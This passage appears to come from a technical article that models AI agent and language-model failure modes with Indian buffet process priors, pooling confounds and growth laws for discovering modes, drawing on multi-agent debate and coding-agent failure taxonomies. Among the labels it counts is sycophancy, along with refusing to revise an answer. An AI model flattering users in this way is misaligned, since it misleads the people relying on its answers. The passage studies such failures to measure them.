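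Pooling could therefore account for part of the correlations of 0.17 to 0.32, but probably not through differences in the overall failure rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists averages, apparently the share of the 14 modes present in a trace, that range from 0.088 to 0.206 across nine combinations of system and model. If half the traces came from each extreme, two typical modes would have a correlation of only about 0.03. Pooling would create larger correlations only if particular modes were concentrated in the same systems. The averages are somewhat doubtful, because three systems have identical values to four decimal places.

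The correlation of 0.63 is harder to explain this way. If the traces were split into two halves, each mode would have to appear in about 77% of the first half and none of the second. Confusion between similar modes, or a real connection between them, seems more plausible.

The traces are public, so anyone can test these explanations. One test is to calculate the correlations separately for each combination of framework, model and benchmark. Another is to shuffle each column within these groups many times, which preserves how often each mode occurs in a group but breaks any link between modes inside it. If the shuffled tables have correlations as high as the original table's, pooling the groups is enough to explain the correlations.

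Grouping runs by system may not be enough. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Nearly every agent attempted every task, so they could compare different agents on the same task. Earlier work had associated longer runs with failure, but the association reversed in this comparison, because hard tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures. A correlation between two failure modes could reverse in the same way.

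Run length may also be a shared cause of failure modes. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) analyzed 914 failures in which the coding agent SWE-Agent had produced a faulty edit. A series of confused attempts occurred in 10.5% of the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% of the longest quarter. Two modes that both had these rates would have a correlation of about 0.21 across equal numbers of short and long runs, even if they were independent at any given length. Another mode, in which the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it, stayed at 10% to 11% regardless of length, so differences in length would not make it correlate with other modes.

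A hierarchical prior can allow failure modes to have different frequencies in known groups, such as systems or tasks. But run length, unlike the system used, can be affected by the failures themselves. Thrashing makes a run longer, so comparing only runs of equal length could remove a real link between modes or create a false one.

### Errors that follow one another

Pitre and colleagues studied the order of errors in debates between language models. They identified the round in which each error first appeared in a failed debate and measured how often another error came later. They compared this with how often the later error appeared after the same round in debates without the earlier error. The ratio of the two rates is the lift, and a lift of 1 means no association.

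| Earlier error | Later error | Frequency of the later error | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Ignored tool result | 11.6% | 2.79 |
| Premature consensus | Ignored correction | 16.5% | 1.62 |
| Ignored tool result | Premature consensus | 70.7% | 1.37 |
| Ignored correction | Premature consensus | 60.4% | 1.22 |

Agents who agree too early may then stop looking at evidence, but the lifts don't show that this direction is stronger than the reverse. After an ignored tool result, premature consensus occurred in 70.7% of cases, compared with a baseline of about 52%. With that baseline, the lift could not have exceeded 1.9. In percentage points, the increase is 19, compared with 7 for ignored tool results after premature consensus. The researchers say that the associations don't establish causes.

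Pooling debates from different datasets may matter here too. The 614 debates about LiveCodeBench programming problems make up 19% of the collection. Agents mishandled edge cases in 27.9% of them, compared with 3.0% of the other debates, and failed to repair a computation in 37.1%, compared with 11.9%. Even if these two errors were independent within each group, failed repairs would be about 1.9 times as common in debates with an edge-case error as in debates without one. Pitre and colleagues report a lift of 1.51 for failed recalculation after an edge-case failure. They matched the baseline by round and length, but apparently not by dataset, so the lift may only reflect which debates were about code.

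Some pairs of failure modes often occur together, but neither tends to follow the other. For example, the lift is close to 1 for premature consensus and persistent wrong framing, the two most common detailed labels.

Two failure modes can also co-occur often simply because each is common. Consensus failures and recovery failures appear together in 78.6% of the failed debates, which the team takes as a sign that the two are entangled. However, consensus failures appear in 83.4% of these debates and recovery failures in 94.9%, so they would appear together in 79.1% if they were independent, and the overlap could not be below 78.3% in any case. The observed overlap is slightly lower than independence predicts, perhaps because the collection contains only failures and almost every failure has at least one of the two modes.

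Knowing the order of events doesn't always improve predictions of failure. *PrefixGuard* compared a monitor with memory of the earlier steps in an agent's run to one without it. Memory improved the average prediction score by 2.4 and 0.5 points on two benchmarks and lowered it by 2.4 and 1.8 points on two others.

A row of the failure table doesn't record the order in which failures occurred. It contains the same two 1s whether premature consensus came before or after the ignored correction. The IBP can therefore recover at most the correlation that a sequence of failures produces, and engineers who want to interrupt the sequence would have to go back to the traces.

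### How two modes become one column

The prior strongly favors merging two modes that always occur together, as the example with ten shared outputs showed. If they share 30 of 100 outputs, the column factor (m − 1)! (N − m)! / N! is about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁷. With α = 1, keeping the second column multiplies the table's probability by half this number, because of the correction for identical columns.

If two failure modes always occur together, the data can't separate them in the linear-Gaussian and logit models. Both models add up the weights of an output's modes, so a single column whose weights are the sums of the two modes' weights predicts exactly the same data. Collecting more outputs won't help unless some of them have one mode without the other.

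Two modes that usually occur together may still be merged even if one sometimes appears alone. Suppose modes A and B occur together in 30 outputs and B occurs alone in five more, so a merged column would have 35 ones. Adding a separate column for A still lowers the prior probability by a factor of about 10²⁷. If the judge flags each symptom of A in 90% of the outputs with A and 5% of the others, the extra column multiplies the likelihood by roughly 2,300 for each question about such a symptom. The checklist would need about eight of these questions to make the merged and separate explanations equally probable.

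Merging failure modes does little harm when one fix would solve them all, as a Python interpreter can for several kinds of mathematical error. It matters more when the fixes differ. Pitre and colleagues recommend evidence checks for premature consensus but a fresh look at the question for wrong framing. If these two always occurred together, an engineer who saw a single column might add the evidence checks and leave the wrong framing unfixed.

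Luan and colleagues kept such distinctions by designing their labels around repairs. They condensed the most common MAST modes into four categories and paired each with its own signal for how to repair the run. An analyst could do something similar with a fitted table by asking whether the outputs in each column would all need the same fix.

Trying a fix also produces new evidence. If an intervention removes mode A and leaves mode B, the next collection will contain outputs with B alone, so the model can learn B's weights separately. When Cemri and colleagues modified ChatDev, clearer role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4%, and an additional check of the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. Labeling the runs before and after each change shows which modes it affected.

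### How an interaction becomes an extra column

The opposite error occurs when two modes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the judge flags a problem in 5% of outputs with neither mode and in 27% of outputs with either mode alone. A logit model then predicts flags in 73% of outputs with both. But the combination might make the language model stop before the problem can appear, so that the judge flags only 5% of these outputs.

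As in the linear-Gaussian example, the model can correct its prediction by adding a column with a negative weight. If 20 of 1,000 outputs have both modes, about five checklist questions with the same pattern would outweigh the prior's penalty for this column. The column would describe a real regularity in the data, but there would still be only two failure modes.

The analysis of personality disorders may contain examples. The feature that Ruiz and colleagues judged spurious largely canceled the effect of the most common feature, and 99% of the people with the spurious feature also had the most common one. The rare feature for paranoid, avoidant and dependent traits never appeared alone either, and 67% of the people with it also had the feature for paranoid personality disorder. The team treats this rare feature as meaningful. It might represent a distinct condition, or it might adjust the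 predictions for people with a certain combination of other features.

A column that almost never appears alone could be a genuine subtype, such as invented citations that occur only in legal answers, or it could reflect an interaction between other modes. To test for an interaction, an analyst could remove the column and add a weight for the combination of the other modes to the observation model. If the model fits equally well, the extra column is unnecessary. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that experts can usually recognize spurious features, but add that an unexpected feature may point to something new.

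### Models that allow correlated modes

*Correlated Non-Parametric Latent Feature Models*, by Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani, accounts for correlations between modes by adding a layer of hidden categories above them. Each output belongs to one or more categories, and each category has a set of modes. Table C links outputs to categories, and table M links categories to modes. Their product CM counts, for each output and mode, how many of the output's categories include that mode. The model uses these counts to fill in the failure table Z.

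One category of failure might be "the search tool was unavailable", with invented citations and outdated facts as its modes. These modes would be correlated because they share a category, but each would keep its own column. The researchers argue that this is better than merging modes that occur together, since a merged column fits poorly when only one of them occurs.

They describe three versions.

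- In the DP-IBP, a Dirichlet process puts each output in exactly one category, and an IBP gives each category its modes. Different categories can share modes, like set meals with some dishes in common.
- In the IBP-IBP, an output can belong to several categories and has every mode that any of them includes.
- The noisy-OR version applies the earlier noisy-OR rule to the categories, without false positives, so an output is more likely to have a mode if several of its categories include it.

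These categories could also represent the hidden groups behind a pooled correlation. In the earlier example, if an analyst didn't know which of the two systems had produced each output, the model could in principle infer two groups with different failure modes.

The DP-IBP recovered both the shapes and the combinations from 700 artificial images in which four shapes appeared in nine combinations. On more complex images, the noisy-OR version often overestimated the number of features and categories. Duplicates tend to disappear if the sampler runs long enough, but the researchers warn that this time can grow exponentially with the size of the dataset. Extra sampling steps that merge duplicates helped on small problems but had little effect on larger, realistic ones.

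The DP-IBP predicted held-out values better than the ordinary IBP on four of five real datasets and much worse on the fifth, which contained development statistics for 155 countries. However, a plain Dirichlet process mixture matched or beat the DP-IBP on four of the five. The researchers attribute this largely to the difficulty of fitting the more complex models. They value the DP-IBP more for its explanations. For example, it described the United States by combining the feature of other highly developed countries with one for high private health spending and large prison populations, instead of giving the country its own cluster.

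The additional layer also reduces the number of modes we should expect, because new outputs mostly reuse existing categories and new categories mostly reuse existing modes. In the ordinary IBP with α = 1, the expected number of modes is 7.5 for a thousand outputs and 14.4 for a million. In the DP-IBP with both concentrations set to 1, it is at most about 2.7 for a thousand outputs and 3.3 for a million. An analyst who expects many rare modes would have to raise the concentrations considerably.

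Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani leave modeling negative correlations to future work. *Correlated Random Measures* (Ranganath and Blei, 2015) explains that groups of features can produce only positive correlations. This is true when an output can join several categories independently. But in the DP-IBP, each output has only one category, so two modes that never share a category cannot occur in the same output.

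Ranganath and Blei's own method can represent both kinds of correlation. It gives each mode a base frequency w and a location ℓ, which is a short list of numbers. Each output draws a list d of the same length from a standard normal distribution. In the simplest version, the log-odds that the output has the mode are

log(w / (1 − w)) + ℓ · d

Modes are more likely to occur in the same outputs if their locations point in the same direction, and less likely if their locations are opposite. For example, if two modes have base frequencies of 10% and one-dimensional locations of 1, their correlation is about 0.11. If one of the locations is −1 instead, the correlation is about −0.08. The method can also give each output its own general tendency to have modes. In the medical data, this tendency reflects that some patients are sicker than others. For agents, it could represent runs with many failures.

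This model is also difficult to fit. Ranganath and Blei define versions for tables of zeros and ones, but they derive and test their algorithm for counts, such as how often each diagnosis appears in a patient's records. In those tests, the method improved predictions for documents, web clicks and health records. Using it on a failure table would require developing and testing a new algorithm. For a first analysis, it would be easier to fit the ordinary IBP and then measure the correlations between its columns within each system and task.

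## Does the model find the right number of modes?

"The number of failure modes" can mean how many we have seen so far, how many more we would see in further failures, or how many exist. The IBP assumes that infinitely many exist, whatever the data. If a fitted model has ten modes, ten is therefore an estimate only of how many appear in the failures we collected. Even that number is uncertain, because we have to infer the failure table from text or judge labels.

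With α = 3, the expected number of modes under the IBP is about 22.5 in the first 1,000 failures, with about 2.1 new ones in the next 1,000. Infinitely many modes remain after that, but nearly all of them are too rare to matter. By the beta-process formula, about 21 modes should have frequencies above one in a thousand, and on average only 0.66 of those should still be unseen after 1,000 failures. An engineer probably cares more about the number of missed modes above a chosen frequency, which is finite under the IBP, than about the total number of modes.

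### Why the count tends to be too high

Chen and colleagues tested the IBP and the phylogenetic IBP on simulated data in which eight groups of rows shared six hidden factors. Both priors produced too many factors because the fitted tables contained many columns with only a few 1s. The researchers then counted only factors that at least five rows shared.

This cut would also remove real modes. By the α/m law, an average of 2.08α modes appear in fewer than five outputs under the IBP. With α = 3 and 1,000 failures, that is about six of the 22.5 expected modes.

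Chen and colleagues compare the overestimate to a result that Miller and Harrison proved for Dirichlet process mixtures. If the data come from a finite number of groups, the posterior for the number of groups does not converge to the true number as we collect more data. The mixture can still describe the data well, because the extra groups may be tiny.

A small calculation suggests why the IBP has a similar weakness. Suppose a judge answers one question about each of 1,000 outputs and flags 10% of them, always by mistake. With α = 1, the prior probability that an output has a mode no other output has is about 1/1,000. If such a mode would make a flag 50% likely, a flag multiplies this probability by 5, and the absence of a flag multiplies it by 0.56. The 100 flagged outputs then have an expected 0.5 modes of their own, and the 900 other outputs have another 0.5. The expected total is one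 mode, even though no such mode exists. With 10,000 outputs, each probability is a tenth as large, but there are ten times as many outputs, so the total is still one.

Asking more questions doesn't change this average, but it makes the problem harder to see. With 20 questions, almost every output is clear evidence against an extra mode, and a few very unusual outputs account for most of the average. A collection of ordinary size may contain none of them.

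Estimating α from the data helps, but the improvement is slow as the number of outputs grows. With the prior that Chen and colleagues use for α, the posterior mean of α for a table with ten modes is 1.3 with 1,000 outputs and 0.7 with a million. The expected number of false single-output modes would fall by the same proportion. This argument falls short of a proof because it treats the other modes as known.

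### What it takes to recover the table

*Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior of the linear-Gaussian model approaches the true ZZᵀ, the matrix that counts how many modes each pair of outputs shares. Tables with different numbers of modes can have the same ZZᵀ, so recovering it perfectly does not guarantee the right number of modes.

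The theorem requires sparse columns, meaning that the share of outputs with any one mode, even the most common, shrinks toward zero as the collection grows. Failures from a fixed source don't meet this condition, because a mode with a frequency of 10% appears in about 10% of them no matter how many we collect.

It also requires many measurements per output, such as the numbers in an embedding. In the most favorable case that Li and colleagues describe, the number of measurements per output must grow faster than N(ln N)², where N is the number of outputs. They say that the earlier theory by Chen and colleagues required growth faster than N³. For 1,000 outputs, these expressions equal about 48,000 and one billion. They are growth rates, not minimum requirements, but collecting more failures increases N without adding items to the judge's checklist.

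The simulations are more encouraging. The table shows the average number of modes that the ordinary IBP found with few and with many measurements per row. Chen and colleagues counted only factors shared by at least five rows, while Li and colleagues counted all factors.

| Simulation | True number | Rows | Few measurements | Many measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first | 6 | 192 | 8.1 (with 20) | 5.9 (with 100) |
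| Chen and colleagues, second | 9 | 120 | 22.5 (with 15) | 11.2 (with 60) |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 100 | 12.7 (with 20) | 10.3 (with 100) |

With 15 measurements per row, the IBP found more than twice the true number of factors even after the cut. A phylogenetic IBP whose tree came from the true table still found 17. A checklist of 15 or 20 yes/no questions would usually provide even less information than as many numerical measurements, so the number of modes found from one warrants particular caution.

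Li and colleagues also tested what happens when modes become more common. They simulated ten modes in 50 outputs with 100 measurements each. When no mode appeared in more than 15 outputs, the model found 10.1 modes on average, and the average error in ZZᵀ, which counts the modes each pair of outputs shares, was 0.1. When modes could appear in up to 25 outputs, the model still found close to the right number, 11.15, but the error rose to 24.6, so it was badly wrong about which outputs shared modes. Failure modes can be this common, since the two most common detailed labels in the debate study by Pitre and colleagues each appear in more than half of the failed debates.

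### Three ways the number of modes can grow

Battiston and Luo (2025), in *An Infinite BART Model*, give the recipe for a three-parameter version of the IBP, which adds two parameters, δ and η, to α. After i outputs, the next output shows an existing mode with probability

(m − η)/(i + δ)

where m is the number of earlier outputs with that mode. It also adds a Poisson-distributed number of new modes.

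Setting η to zero gives the two-parameter IBP. A mode seen in m of the i earlier outputs then appears in the next output with probability m/(i + δ), and the number of new modes has a mean of αδ/(i + δ). The earlier outputs contain αi mode occurrences on average, so the next output repeats an average of αi/(i + δ) modes. Adding the mean number of new modes gives α, whatever the value of δ. We can therefore use α to set the mean number of modes per output and δ to set how widely outputs share them.

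With α = 3 and 1,000 failures, the expected total number of modes is 5.2 for δ = 0.1, 22.5 for δ = 1 (the ordinary IBP) and 140 for δ = 10. The average output has three modes in each case. As δ approaches zero, all outputs share the same few modes, and as δ becomes very large, almost every output has modes of its own.

The second parameter resolves the earlier mismatch with ErrorAtlas, where the one-parameter IBP needed 1.8 modes per output to reach 17 categories. Setting α = 1 and δ = 2 gives an average of one mode per output and an expected total of 16.9. But the number of modes per output would still follow a Poisson distribution, while every failure in ErrorAtlas has exactly one category.

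In the two-parameter version, the number of modes still grows logarithmically with the number of failures, N. If η is between 0 and 1, it instead grows roughly as N to the power η. With η = 0.5, once N is large, examining four times as many failures reveals about twice as many modes. New modes appear much faster than under logarithmic growth, and many stay rare.

At the other extreme, the total number of modes can level off. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) draws this total from a Poisson distribution and the frequency of each mode from a beta distribution. Each output then shows each mode with probability equal to that mode's frequency. The total is finite but unknown, so its posterior can be used to estimate how many modes exist. The rows remain exchangeable, so a Gibbs sampler can still treat each one as the last customer.

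The following table compares the expected number of modes seen under the three laws. Under each law, an output has three modes on average. The power law uses δ = 1 and η = 0.5. The last column assumes an average of 30 modes in total, with frequencies drawn from a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution.

| Failures examined | Logarithmic | Power law | Leveling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 16 | 13.6 |
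| 100 | 15.6 | 62 | 23.9 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 208 | 28.1 |
| 10,000 | 29.4 | 671 | 29.4 |

The logarithmic and leveling-off laws predict the same total number of modes after 10,000 failures, but in the next 90,000 failures the logarithmic law predicts about seven more modes and the leveling-off law predicts less than one. We can't tell which law is right from a single count, so we need the whole discovery curve.

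In a simulation with four true factors, Ohn compared the convergent IBP with the two-parameter IBP as the number of rows increased from 50 to 300. The two-parameter IBP increasingly overestimated the number of factors, while the convergent IBP stayed close to four. But with the settings used, the prior expected number of factors at 300 rows was roughly 35 for the two-parameter IBP and one for the convergent IBP. The simulation shows that an unsuitable prior can inflate the count. However, only ten rows had any factor, so all the added rows were empty, whereas new failures from a fixed source would keep showing the same modes.

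### Does discovery slow down logarithmically?

Arbuzov and colleagues assume a logarithmic law for language model errors. Their postulate is that the number of distinct modes after T observed failures is at most

A + σ ln T

and also can't exceed the total number of modes the system can reach. Here A and σ are constants for one "patch", meaning a fixed combination of tasks, users, tools, data sources, rules and evaluation criteria over a period of time. Changing any of these can change which modes are possible. In the IBP, α plays the same role as σ, except that the IBP describes an average with no maximum, while the postulate sets an upper limit.

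The researchers use σ = 1.85 as a cautious planning value. With this value, if the number of modes stays close to the postulate's limit, finding five more modes requires about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many. Engineers would then find the common modes quickly and gain little from searching for the rest.

Arbuzov and colleagues say that this is an assumption, not a theorem. Even if a few modes account for most failures, the number of distinct modes can still grow as a power law, as the number of distinct words usually does in a growing collection of text. They estimated σ at between 0.87 and 1.85 from the final sizes of three published taxonomies. They acknowledge that these totals "are not discovery curves" and that the missing test is to count the modes in samples of different sizes within one patch.

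A final total is weak evidence for any growth law. With A set to zero, as in this calibration, σ can be adjusted to match any single total, and so can the constant in a power law. ErrorAtlas also pools many models and datasets rather than covering a single patch, and its prompts capped the number of categories.

### The curve from the debate study

Pitre and colleagues published a curve that comes closer to the missing test. They drew random samples from their 3,211 failed debates, counted how many of their 26 detailed labels appeared in each sample, and averaged the counts over ten samples of each size. Under the one-parameter IBP, a sample of n failures should contain a share H_n/H_N of the modes found in all N failures, where H_n is the nth harmonic number. This share does not depend on α, so we can compare the prediction with the curve without fitting any parameters.

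The table also includes the power-law and leveling-off models with the same settings as before.

| Debates sampled | Labels found | Logarithmic | Power law | Leveling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 52% | 11% | 75% |
| 200 | 91.9% | 68% | 24% | 89% |
| 500 | 95.4% | 79% | 39% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 95% | 79% | 99% |

The labels appeared much sooner than the IBP predicts. A sample of 50 debates contained about 21 of the 26 labels, while the IBP's expected number was 13.5. Under the IBP, the probability of finding at least 21 in a sample of 50 is about 0.2%. The leveling-off model comes much closer, even though its settings were not fitted to these data.

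The published number of debates with each label explains the shape of the curve. From those numbers, we should expect samples of 50, 200, 500 and 2,000 debates to contain 83%, 91%, 95% and 99% of the labels. Most labels are common enough to appear almost immediately. The curve then rises slowly, mainly because a few labels are rare, such as misreading a tool's output (14 debates), refusing to revise an answer (five) and sycophancy (one).

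However, this is a weak test, because the researchers had already used all 3,211 debates to create the list of labels. Their curve measures how quickly known labels reappear, so it has to reach 100% by the last debate, even if one more debate would reveal something new. A true discovery curve would measure how quickly people encounter problems that need a new label.

The procedure also removed some of the evidence we need, because it merged similar tags and discouraged one-off labels. If this eliminated 20 genuine modes that each appeared in one debate, restoring them would lower the share found in the first 50 debates from 80.8% to about 46%. That is below the IBP's prediction of 52%, so decisions about a small number of rare labels could reverse the result.

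The growth curve also depends on how finely the failures are categorized. All six broad categories appeared within the first 50 debates, so their curve would be flat almost from the start. Dividing the 26 labels further would make the curve rise for longer. A growth law therefore depends on the rule for deciding when two failures are the same, as well as on the failures themselves.

To check their taxonomy, Pitre and colleagues also had three annotators describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates without seeing the labels, then matched the descriptions to the taxonomy. Of the errors described, 93.4% matched one of the detailed labels. The other 6.6% could include modes missing from the taxonomy, although some may be vague descriptions or repeated examples of the same problem.

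For a better test, annotators could examine failures in random order and add a mode only when no existing one fits. They would need to decide in advance how different two problems must be to count as separate modes. A second group could repeat the work in another order. If a judge does the labeling instead, people should check the new modes it proposes. A judge that invents a new label for 1% of failures would add ten false modes per 1,000, making the discovery curve rise in a straight line.

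### Predicting modes that nobody has seen

Suppose two collections of 100 failures each contain 15 modes. In the first, every mode appears in at least ten outputs. In the second, 12 of the modes appear only once. The one-parameter IBP makes the same prediction for both, although most people would expect the second to have more modes left to discover. The estimate of α depends only on the number of outputs and the total number of modes, so it is the same for both collections. With α set to its most probable value, 2.9, the model predicts about two new modes in the next 100 failures.

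James proved the general result behind this in 2017, and *Extended feature allocation models* (Beraha, Camerlenghi and Ghilotti, 2025) discusses it. In a large family of priors that includes the one-, two- and three-parameter IBPs, once the parameters are fixed, the chance of discovering new modes depends only on the number of outputs examined, not on the modes already seen or their frequencies.

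These priors generate modes and their frequencies from a Poisson process, which scatters points independently over a space. Whether a mode appears in the first 100 outputs depends only on its own frequency and chance, so the seen modes are independent of the unseen ones. Under these priors, finding many modes therefore provides no evidence about how many remain.

Beraha and colleagues also prove the converse, that if predictions about new modes depend only on the number of outputs, the prior must come from a Poisson process. They then identify the priors whose predictions also depend on the number of modes seen. In these priors, either the overall rate of the Poisson process is random, or the total number of modes is random and finite.

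The convergent IBP with fixed parameters belongs to the Poisson family, so the number of new modes it predicts does not depend on how many have already been found. With the settings in the growth table, it predicts 30 modes in total and about two new ones after 1,000 failures. If those failures had already revealed 50 modes, it would still predict about two more. Giving the expected total its own prior would allow the estimate to rise above 30 in that case.

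An analyst can also estimate the extra parameters of the two- and three-parameter IBPs from the data. The many single-output modes in the second collection would then raise the predicted number of new modes indirectly, by changing these estimates and therefore the growth law that the model applies to every mode.

Extended feature allocation models also use the content of the modes. Under standard priors, a mode's description is an arbitrary name, so "wrong leap year" is no closer to "wrong time zone" than to "invented citation". The extended models represent each mode by its position in a space, such as an embedding of its description, and let these positions depend on one another. Beraha and colleagues develop a version in which modes form clusters. It predicts both unseen modes that belong to known clusters and unseen modes that belong to new ones.

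They apply this version to data on 221 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, with patients as rows and 469 genetic variants as columns. A language model turned text descriptions of the variants into embeddings. Failure modes could be treated similarly. If a collection already contains several different date errors, the model could predict more date errors without predicting more invented citations.

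Another version makes modes less likely to lie close together. Beraha and colleagues apply it to the locations of trees in a forest, but for failures it might reduce the number of near-duplicate columns. However, both versions assume that we can observe which features each row has. Hidden failure modes would require an extension to hidden features, which the researchers mention as a possibility.

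There are also simpler ways to predict the number of unseen modes. The Good–Toulmin estimator, which statisticians originally developed for counting species, uses the number of modes seen once, twice, three times and so on. To predict how many new modes will appear if we double the collection, it calculates

f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + …

where f₁ is the number of modes that appear in exactly one output, f₂ the number in exactly two, and so on. If these numbers followed the IBP's α/m law exactly, the sum would be α ln 2, which is also the IBP's prediction for a large collection.

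The two can differ on real data. Each of the 26 debate labels adds one to the sum if it appears in an odd number of debates and subtracts one if the number is even. The complete sum predicts six new labels in the next 3,211 debates, while its first term alone predicts one. The IBP with α = 3 predicts 2.1. Knowing whether a common label appears in 714 or 715 debates doesn't help predict unseen labels, so the estimator has to reduce the influence of the later terms.

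In *Online activity prediction via generalized Indian buffet process models*, Beraha, Masoero and colleagues (2025) study the same prediction problem for website visitors. Each day is a row and each user is a column, and the goal is to predict how many new users will appear after a short pilot period. They note that methods like Good–Toulmin can become much less accurate when predicting far beyond the pilot. Methods that assume a fixed total number of users have another weakness, because if every user has some chance of appearing each day, the predicted number of new users must eventually level off at the assumed total minus those already seen.

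Their method uses a prior that allows power-law growth and whose predictions depend on how many users have already appeared. In tests on public data and 759 company experiments, it was competitive with other methods and often more accurate, especially when the pilot was short. This is encouraging, but someone has to decide whether a new failure shows an old mode, while a computer can recognize a returning user by account number.

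One could run a similar test on failures by fitting several growth laws to the first half of a random sample, predicting the number of new modes in the second half, and then having annotators label that half without a fixed list. With α = 3 and 1,000 failures in each half, the IBP predicts 2.1 new modes and gives a 94% probability to four or fewer. The power-law model in the table predicts about 88, so one such experiment could easily distinguish the two laws. It would be much less useful for choosing between the IBP and the leveling-off model, which predicts 0.6, because even if the IBP were right, there would be a 12% chance of finding no new modes.
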